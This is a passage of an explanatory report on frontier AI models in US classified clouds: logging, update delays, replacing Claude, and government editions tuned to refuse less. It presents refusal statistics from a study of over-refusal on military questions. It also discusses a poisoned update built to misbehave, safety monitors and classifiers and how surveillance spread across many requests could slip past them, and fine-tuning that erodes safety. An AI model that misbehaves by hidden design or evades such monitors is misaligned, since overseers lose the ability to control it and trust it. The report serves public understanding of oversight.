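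6. The agency's account stores a log. People whom the agency authorizes can read it, perhaps including her supervisor, a security officer or an investigator with the right clearance.

Anthropic's staff cannot read the exchange at any of these steps unless the agency decides to show it to them.

The last step is the least certain, because the log may contain very little. AWS's activity record shows which account called which model and when, while "invocation logging" captures the full text of requests and answers. AWS's *Capability 1. Providing developers and data scientists with secure access* recommends invocation logging but notes that it is off by default. The customer owns these logs and controls who may open them, and AWS says that neither it nor the model's maker can see them. Bedrock itself does not retain the text of requests and answers.

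An investigator six months later could therefore find the whole exchange, or only a record that the analyst used Claude at 7:40 one morning. The integrator's application may keep its own history, and agency rules may require full logging. But people inside the agency make those choices, and the investigator has to know that a log exists before asking for it.

Google's cloud divides the work differently. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes an infrastructure team that patches the system and watches security logs, and a platform team that controls users' access and can also view logs. In April 2026 Google announced a gateway for its distributed cloud that traces and logs every call to a model (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). If a classified site uses the gateway, it should have at least a trace of each request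 without anyone having to remember to turn on a setting. Sambi did not specify whether the trace includes the full text.

### Updates and the lag behind public versions

Each new version of a model has to cross the air gap too. For Google's smaller portable appliance, staff transfer the update files from Google's online storage to an "upgrade machine", according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's larger system has "zero-touch updates", but on an air-gapped network that phrase can only refer to automation after the files are inside.

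Delayed updates affect safety as well as convenience. If a provider discovers a trick that makes its model ignore restrictions, it can fix its public service within hours, but the copy in the enclave remains vulnerable until someone brings in the fix and the agency accepts it.

Four announcements allow a rough measure of the delay:

| Model | Public release | Announced in a classified cloud | Delay |
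|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025, Azure Top Secret | About eight months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | January 2025, AWS Top Secret | About three months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2025, AWS Secret, as Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | About eight weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026, Azure Secret and Top Secret | About five weeks |

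The delay seems to be shrinking. GPT-4o had to wait for approval of the whole Azure OpenAI Service, one of 26 products that Microsoft (2025) cleared for its Top Secret cloud at once. Microsoft could add GPT-5.2 to a service that already had approval, and its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) credits government customers with speeding up the release. But there are only four cases, and companies have more reason to publicize a fast arrival than a slow one. The dates also show when a cloud operator offered a model, and an analyst gets it only after her agency and its integrator switch over.

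Hardware can also delay a model's installation. Large new models need powerful chips, and the operator has to install those chips in the isolated data centre because a classified region can't use the commercial cloud's spare capacity. In December 2025, Microsoft was still expanding its Secret and Top Secret clouds' supply of AI chips with NVIDIA's H200 (Microsoft, 2025). Google's isolated cloud already supported NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in August 2025.

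Providers' safety terms are a newer obstacle. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 on the ordinary version of Bedrock to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. AWS and the provider consider exemptions case by case. An agency could hardly send intercepted messages to Anthropic on those terms. For models like these to run in a classified enclave, Anthropic would have to waive this monitoring there or find people inside who could do it.

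Unclassified government clouds don't face all of these barriers. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached Azure Government in September 2026, but it does not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. Officials may therefore have a better model for unclassified work than for classified work.

### What it takes to replace a model

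After the order in early 2026 to remove Claude, people gave unusually frank estimates of how long replacing it would take. The estimates ranged from minutes to more than a year, largely because people were estimating different tasks.

Changing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American, which quoted a source close to Palantir as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". That estimate presumably assumes that the new model is already inside the enclave and has the approvals it needs. After the swap, the application sends its requests to the new model.

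People familiar with the dispute gave Defense One much longer estimates. They thought the military could need three months or more to have such a powerful tool on classified networks again, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability fully. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, because a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with another. They would also have to reconsider how they share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, then check that the new model performed as expected.

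The choice of host also affected how easy a model was to deploy. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Competing developers had closer ties to other clouds and had tuned their models to other chips, so moving a model to a new environment could waste months of engineering work.

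On 6 March 2026, the Pentagon gave all parts of the department 180 days, until 2 September, to stop using Anthropic's products, according to a memo quoted in the company's brief. Michael roughly estimated that a tenth of classified work had still not moved by 10 September. If that deadline still applied, the department missed it for that work. The same estimate suggests that the twelve-month forecast was too pessimistic for most of the work.

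It is harder to say when the change would affect users. Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, expected the risk of it to be somewhat higher early in the transition. Analysts who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to double-check. With a new model, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes, even though the new model made different ones.

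## How the models are altered and tested for government use

The copy of a model in a classified enclave may behave differently from the public version, because providers alter some models to refuse fewer government requests. Many refusals protect the public, but they can also keep intelligence analysts from doing their jobs.

### Why ordinary models refuse intelligence work

The provider of a public chatbot usually cannot tell from a request who is asking or why. An analyst who needs to know how a militant group builds its bombs would type much the same question as someone who wants to build one. Providers therefore train models to refuse whole categories of request, including many that are routine in government. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a general usage policy that forbids customers from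 exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons or watching people without their consent. Military and intelligence agencies do all of these things, often lawfully.

Civilian agencies run into the same problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic, but the judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

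*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often public models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common but likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers put these to 31 public models. They counted flat refusals separately from deflections, in which a model gives a vague answer or changes the subject, and also counted blank replies. The table gives the results for five of the models. In the few remaining cases, the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

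| Public model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |

These figures overstate how often the models would refuse ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions they expected to cause trouble. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. The differences between models are more informative, since every model got the same questions. GPT-5.2 refused about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, yet Microsoft offers GPT-5.2 in its classified clouds. If the classified copy behaved like the public one, analysts would have found it nearly useless for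 questions of this kind. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Microsoft had altered it.

### Four ways to reduce refusals

Suppose an analyst asks a model to translate a bomb-making manual that soldiers captured from a militant group, and the model refuses. A provider or its government customer could respond in several ways.

Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The provider trains a finished model on extra examples, perhaps of good answers to analysts' questions, until it translates the manual. Someone then has to transfer the new weights across the air gap.

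System instructions are standing text the software adds before every request. They could tell the model that its users are intelligence analysts and that captured manuals are normal working material. Changing them leaves the model's weights the same, and whoever builds the application, often the integrator, can do it in minutes. Small edits can have large effects. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, blamed a change xAI had made to the system instructions.

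Filters work outside the model. After the model has written the translation, a classifier might flag it as bomb-making content and block it. The operator can loosen or remove the filter without changing the model. FitzGerald and colleagues counted blank replies separately because they presumed that filters had caused them and that a military customer could remove those filters fairly easily.

An exception in the usage policy changes only what the customer is allowed to do. The analyst no longer breaks the rules by asking for the translation, but the model may still refuse her. A model trained to translate such manuals can also do so for a user whose contract forbids it. An overseer therefore cannot rely on the contract alone to know what a government edition will do.

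### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their government models

When it launched Claude Gov in June 2025, Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. In its court complaint, Anthropic describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks, which means it changed the model's weights as well as the rules for its use. The company also says in the complaint that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

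Anthropic also loosened the usage policy and the filters. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Commercial Claude has filters that can intervene during use, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt and cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these among the undisputed facts, which makes them better evidence than a product announcement, although they come largely from Anthropic's own sworn statements.

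Anthropic's assurance about "the same rigorous safety testing" is limited because two models can get different results on the same tests. A model altered to refuse less should score differently on any test that counts refusals, but Anthropic gave no scores in either the announcement or the complaint. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much less Claude Gov refuses, or whether it also refuses less often when a request is one that no agency needs it to answer.

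OpenAI presented its approach as stricter. In February 2026 it wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models and was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It added that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

The court's account of Claude Gov partly supports that comparison, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy there. But OpenAI could put a model through safety training and still make it refuse far less than the public ChatGPT does. That would not break OpenAI's promise, which did not include equal refusal rates.

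It is unclear whether the classified versions of Gemini and Grok have had similar changes. Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their Pentagon contracts, Biddle reported.

### The dispute over contract version P00003

In September 2026, an amended version of the July 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon raised the question of whether OpenAI had agreed to supply a model that rarely refuses requests. The Intercept obtained the document, numbered P00003, through a public records lawsuit.

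According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, P00003 has a heading for work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI must test and refine on sets of national security problems. P00003 defines these as models built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". It gives no number for "minimal" and does not identify the problem sets or the kinds of request the models should stop refusing. The government blacked out much of the surrounding text.

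The Intercept had several reasons to think that this was the signed contract. It had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents, not drafts, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied this, saying the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the Pentagon agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement does not contain it.

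A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the records case first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Later that day, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Emil Michael, then told The Intercept that the document might have been a draft. He was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and said he would check whether the Pentagon could share the correct contract, but then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department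 of War contract with OpenAI".

Bliss's denial covered only active contracts, so it could be true even if the parties had signed the wording on 6 February and replaced it later that month. Evans went further, saying that OpenAI had never agreed to the wording. One explanation that fits most of the evidence is that two texts carried the number P00003 and the parties signed the one that nobody has released. In that case, the lawyer's first answer would have been a mistake. The released records are not enough to confirm this.

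On 27 February OpenAI signed the later contract, which covers classified networks. It has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it, so this contract does not settle the matter either. By early December 2026 the promised "correct document" did not appear to be public.

Evans's own account shows that the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI accepted it. Biddle counted two documents in which the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, and the Pentagon and OpenAI said both were drafts.

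It is also unclear how much the phrase would have required. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is possible, but the phrase mentions only refusals, and filters could still block some answers. A model with minimal refusal rates could also have gone through safety training, so OpenAI could have supplied one without technically breaking its promise about "guardrails off" models.

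### Who tests a government edition before use

The provider tests its model first and knows the most about how it was made, but it usually lacks the classified material the model will handle. The July 2025 contracts are meant to close that gap. According to Biddle, they allow the Pentagon to give the companies test data based on its own uses, along with briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform, join them in exercises that simulate real situations, and forecast the risks their next models may pose.

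Khlaaf objects that this lets companies judge the dangers of their own products. She told Biddle that the forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on speculative risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The heading in OpenAI's contract suggests a similar conflict of interest, because it lists testing the mission models as part of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. The objection would be weaker if officials also ran thorough tests of their own.

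The Pentagon has disclosed little about any such tests. After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the department's Chief Digital and AI Office what it had done to establish that the four companies' models were trustworthy. A defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, called the reply a missed opportunity. He thought officials should have said plainly that they would examine the companies' testing. He wanted the companies to share their results for operational use, and the government to be able to run its own tests for such use.

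The multilayered testing that Anthropic described in its court brief may still have followed, because a prototype contract comes well before deployment. But the most reassuring account of the Pentagon's testing then comes from Anthropic, which is a supplier.

The Pentagon also has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new military systems work in realistic conditions. The department halved the office's size in 2025. Khlaaf took this as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, with less of the scrutiny that new systems have had since the 1980s. It is unclear whether the office has tested any government edition.

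In the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials can observe what goes into and comes out of such a model but cannot work out its behaviour by reading its weights, so they have to test it.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. It is unclear whether CAISI has tested Claude Gov or another government edition, or whether it works on classified networks. If it does, some of its results are probably classified.

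Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in August that he and four other Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for these models.

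Even if the administration published those standards, they might reveal little about the government editions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. That order dealt with who could use the models, which is a separate question from whether they give American analysts accurate answers.

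Most of the detailed results that outsiders can read are for commercial models. They come from the reports that providers publish with new releases and from independent measurements such as EdgeRunner's. Outsiders had neither for Reflection, which still had no public model when Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) questioned its contract in July.

### Whether public evaluations carry over

An evaluation of a commercial model applies to one set of weights running with particular instructions and filters. Further training changes the weights, and its effect on refusals is hard to predict.

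Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using two small open models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. They trained each model further on about 14,600 general questions and answers, with anything related to safety removed. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, on subjects such as crime and hate speech, and counted how many each model fulfilled. The further training substantially increased that number in every case, although the training material was harmless.

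The size of the rise also depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each training run five times and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the order of the examples. The widest gap was between two copies of Meta's model, which fulfilled 73 per cent and 82 per cent of the unsafe requests. A provider that knows exactly how it trained a government edition would therefore still have to test the finished copy.

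Unfamiliar material seems to have caused most of the damage. When Fraser and colleagues trained Meta's model on its own answers to the same questions, it fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on answers written by people. This is a concern for government editions, which are presumably trained on intelligence and military documents unlike anything in a public chatbot's training data.

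But the experiment probably exaggerates the risk for a model like Claude Gov. The two models were very small by current standards, and the researchers deliberately left out safety examples, which a provider can add back.

EdgeRunner's measurements show that further training can also leave refusals almost unchanged. The company built one of its military models on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The original refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, and the version with military training refused 96.7 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues then altered the weights again to target refusals, and the rate fell to 29.0 per cent. Scores on other military tasks dropped by an average of only 2 per cent, so a test of military knowledge alone would have shown little of this change. Published scores for knowledge and skill may therefore carry over to a government edition better than published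 findings about what the model refuses.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In an experiment cited by Fraser and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on unrelated questions. A provider that retrains a model for cyber operations would need to test much more than its cyber skills.

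A government edition can behave differently from the public model even if the two have the same weights. In EdgeRunner's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave blank replies to 12.8 per cent of the veterans' questions, probably because of filters on the commercial service. Claude Gov has no filter that can block a request, so some of those questions might get an answer on a classified network. The integrator's system instructions and the documents its software adds to each prompt could also change the results. To find out how the installed edition behaves, an evaluator would have to test it inside the enclave, which requires a clearance and the agency's permission.

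## What the company can see and control after installation

Once a model is running in a classified enclave, its provider wants to know whether officials are keeping to the contract, while the Pentagon wants to be sure that the provider cannot interfere. Both concerns depend on whether the provider can see users' requests, block them, change the model or switch it off.

Suppose an official asks a model to match phone location records, which the agency bought from a data broker, with the names of Americans who attended a protest. If the official were an ordinary business customer, the provider could have the power to learn of the request, block it, cancel the contract and shut off the model. In a classified cloud, the provider may have some of these powers without the others. For example, a filter can block the request without anyone at the company learning of it, and the model can keep answering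 requests after the company cancels the contract.

Public evidence covers two arrangements. Anthropic handed over a finished model and says it kept none of these powers over the installed copy. OpenAI says it runs a safety stack (the filters, monitoring and other controls around a model) as part of its classified deployment.

### Anthropic's account of the installed copy

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the fullest description of what the company can see and control after installation in a sworn declaration for its California lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the declaration in August 2026 and noted that the government had not rebutted it.

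According to the declaration, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users send to Claude or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor gives those prompts. If the monitor rated the request about the protesters as highly dangerous, the company would not find out. The court did not say who can read the scores, or whether anyone does.

Anthropic cannot block a request while the model is in use. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a detector that reads a model's internal activity.) The only remaining safeguard is the training the model received before delivery. If Claude Gov learned to refuse requests like the official's, the installed copy will still refuse them without Anthropic's involvement. But the company cannot tell whether the model refused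 or the official reworded the request and got an answer.

Anthropic cannot change the installed model without the customer's cooperation. Ramasamy explained that engineers cannot patch Claude as they would ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud operators and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

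Anthropic states in its appeal brief that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" for Claude and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to disable a running model. Some Anthropic engineers hold clearances and could work on an installed copy in person. According to the brief, only the Pentagon could give them that access, and they would do the Pentagon's work under its supervision. Their presence would therefore not give the company independent access.

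Anthropic had an interest in presenting itself as powerless, because the Pentagon was calling it a potential saboteur. But the Pentagon controls the systems and was well placed to show any remote connection, and it produced no evidence of one. Anthropic's account also fits what AWS publishes about its hosting service, where providers cannot access the accounts that hold their models.

Anthropic was describing only its "existing arrangements" with the Pentagon, and a future contract or another agency's installation could work differently. The court found that Anthropic lacks "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses Claude, which does not rule out the company learning about that use from officials and contractors.

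### The Pentagon's claim of an operational veto

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued the opposite in a memo of 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" and could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during combat operations. In its first court filing, the Pentagon warned of the risk from Anthropic's access to the department's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

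Part of the claim rests on a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's usage limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operational decisions and says it proposed contract wording that disclaimed any veto.

Even in Michael's version, this power would have depended on an official calling Anthropic. An official who went ahead without calling might have broken the usage terms, but Anthropic could not have used the model to enforce them and probably would not have known about the breach. "Veto" is a reasonable word for a contractual right to say no, but it is misleading if it implies that Anthropic could stop the software.

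The technical part of the claim changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In their summary judgment briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would supply a new version it had secretly trained to misbehave.

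This narrower argument is stronger, because Anthropic agrees that it can influence its models before deployment. Testing could miss a hidden flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, but that is true of every model on the Pentagon's networks. The California judge observed that many defence software vendors could also slip unwanted functions into an update.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, holding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear concerns Claude's design, so it is compatible with Anthropic's evidence that it has no kill switch for a copy already in use.

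Anthropic could still stop supplying new versions, but that would have had little immediate effect on an installed copy, and the government had ways to press for continued help. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

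No court tested whether the government could have forced Anthropic to cooperate in this way. Anthropic did not try to withdraw abruptly, and it promised to help with a transition that would avoid disrupting military operations.

### What OpenAI says its safety stack can do

OpenAI claims much more control. In its account of the February 2026 agreement, it wrote that it runs the safety stack, has "full discretion" over it and keeps cleared staff "in the loop". It said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, including by running and updating classifiers. The red lines prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions.

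If this is right, OpenAI can see and block at least some requests on a classified network, while Anthropic cannot. A classifier inside the enclave could stop the request about the protesters without waiting for a person to carry records across the air gap.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a 27 February memo to his staff that a news site later published. He was writing about a rival within hours of the Pentagon cutting ties with his own company, so his opinion is hardly neutral. But he had unusual experience of the subject, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks.

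The contract might settle some of this, but Biddle reports that the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the version dated 27 February. It is unclear from the heading whether OpenAI oversees how the Pentagon uses the system, the Pentagon oversees OpenAI's work, or both. OpenAI's public statement also omits several details on which its claim depends.

### Who reads the alerts, and whom they can tell

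OpenAI has not said who receives an alert when a classifier flags a request. The alert could go to OpenAI's cleared researchers, the agency's security office or a log that nobody regularly checks. It is useful only if the person who reads it has the clearance and need to know required to see the flagged request.

False alerts can also take up much of reviewers' time. Suppose a network handles 100,000 requests a day, ten of which break the surveillance limit. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other requests would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts would take roughly 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more breaches. These figures are invented, but any search for rare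 events has the same problem.

OpenAI describes two kinds of cleared employee. "Forward-deployed" engineers help the government, while safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The company did not define "in the loop", which could mean that the researchers review flagged requests or only that they advise on improvements. Its only specific statement about the researchers' work is that they will "help improve systems over time".

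The contract is clearer about the engineers. According to Biddle, they help government employees set up and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and warfare, told Biddle that the papers show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. An engineer who makes the system useful to a command may learn a lot about how the command uses it. But the engineer also depends on the command for access, so reporting that use would be awkward.

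Suppose one of OpenAI's researchers finds the request about the protesters. The researcher could raise it with the agency, or with colleagues who have the necessary clearance and need to know. If the details were classified, telling an uncleared executive at headquarters what was in the request would normally be a crime. The researcher could perhaps say that there was a problem, if the agency agreed that this much was unclassified. Executives with clearances would still face the need-to-know rule.

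OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, a decision that would presumably fall to its executives. They would first have to learn about the breach, and if the government disputed it, they would need evidence they could put before a court. The phrase "independently verify" may therefore be accurate only in the sense that a few OpenAI employees inside the enclave can check some of what happens there. It is unclear whether the company as a whole could act on what those employees found.

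OpenAI also expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers and cloud providers, where company leaders could raise general concerns. OpenAI describes the group as a forum for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, and has not said that the group will handle alerts or suspected breaches.

### Who has the last word on a block

OpenAI is promised "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the contract wording it published also lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to certain conditions. The published wording does not settle which promise would prevail if a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful.

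OpenAI can keep "updating classifiers" only while the Pentagon cooperates, because the agency that a new classifier is meant to check has to let it across the air gap. If OpenAI's stack blocks an official's request, the official might also be able to send it to another company's model.

It is also unclear whether requests to the OpenAI models in Microsoft's classified clouds pass through the stack.

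Enforcing a limit could also be risky for OpenAI's business. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion read "deny" in the supply chain law as meaning "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge's warning about contractors "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions on an article's functioning". She argued that, under the majority's reading, such a company becomes a supply chain risk if the Pentagon considers its restrictions unreasonable.

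CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, and the dissent is not the law. But the description fits OpenAI's account of its own deployment better than Anthropic's. Anthropic swore that it could not enforce its limits through the installed model, while OpenAI advertises that it can. A provider in OpenAI's position has a reason to hesitate before blocking something the Pentagon wants.

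### Whether a classifier can recognize unlawful surveillance

A classifier can probably recognize a blunt request to track protesters by name. It will be much less reliable on requests whose legality depends on facts not in the text.

An analyst could use the same words to make a lawful request or an unlawful one. For example, an analyst might ask for a list of everyone who called a certain phone number, ranked by how often they called. The request may be lawful if the number belongs to an arms dealer abroad and the agency obtained the records under its foreign intelligence powers. It may be unlawful if the number belongs to an American journalist and the agency lacked a required court order.

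OpenAI's amended contract prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. This makes the classifier's task even harder, because it would have to detect both whose data is being used and what the user intends.

The integrator's software could help by labeling each set of records with its source and the legal authority that covers it. A classifier could then flag a request if the label was missing or did not match the task. Because the agency would supply the labels, OpenAI could check whether officials' requests were consistent with them but could not independently check whether the labels were correct.

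Surveillance can also be spread over many requests. An application might ask the model to summarize the records of a million people, one person at a time, and each request could look like routine analysis. To detect the pattern, the monitoring system would have to store and compare past requests, and someone with access would have to act on the result.

OpenAI also has a protection that does not depend on a classifier. It said the Pentagon had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one to do so. Checking that a whole agency is excluded is easier than judging the purpose of each request, but other parts of the military also handle intelligence about people.

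Cloud-only deployment also limits use in weapons. A model in a data centre cannot guide a drone that has lost its communications link. OpenAI argues that its agreement therefore cannot support fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on the device. This barrier is firmer than a classifier because no prompt can get around it. However, an integrator could connect the cloud model to targeting software over a network, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its staff, its classifiers or the contract to catch a forbidden use.

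Judging by the details OpenAI has published, its safety stack probably makes obvious breaches of the agreement harder and may leave a record of them, if it works as OpenAI describes. Those details do not justify OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "cannot happen" under the agreement.

### Google and xAI

Much less is public about the other two developers, Google and xAI. According to Biddle, the contract papers the government has released for them contain no section on system oversight. This is weak evidence that either company's contracts lack such a section, because the released papers do not include the classified contracts.

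Google could be in a different position from the other developers because it also sells an isolated cloud. If Google runs a classified installation itself, its cleared employees might see security logs in their role as cloud operators, but they would not necessarily be able to read prompts or pass anything to the people who develop Gemini. If a partner runs the installation, Google might see very little.

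Under its 2025 contract, Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" for the Pentagon. The contract allows mission briefings, from which Google could learn what sort of work the military wants its model to do. Neither the seminars nor the briefings can replace records of what users asked.

No public source describes xAI, now part of SpaceX, as running a safety stack on classified networks or having cleared staff who monitor how officials use Grok there. SpaceX may have kept some controls, or it may have handed over a model much as Anthropic did.

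### What Anthropic knew about military operations

The 2026 US bombing campaign against Iran is a practical test of what a provider can see. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the campaign, including for "target identification". Using Claude in March did not necessarily break Hegseth's ban, which included the six-month transition, although Biddle describes the use as happening despite the ban.

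"Target identification" could mean anything from searching intelligence reports for possible military sites to recommending which building to bomb. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A human's final decision does not show how much the model contributed to it or whether anyone caught the model's mistakes.

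Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that, Biddle reports, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Amodei said he did not know. The Journal's report about the wider campaign does not establish that Claude played any part in this strike.

Amodei's answer is what one would expect if Anthropic's sworn statements are true. It does not prove them, because an executive who knew something classified could not have discussed it. But Amodei did not give a flat denial, which would have been much better for the company's reputation.

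Anthropic knew in general terms what the military was doing with Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists uses that include intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. A company can know this much from its contracts and conversations with customers, without seeing any prompts.

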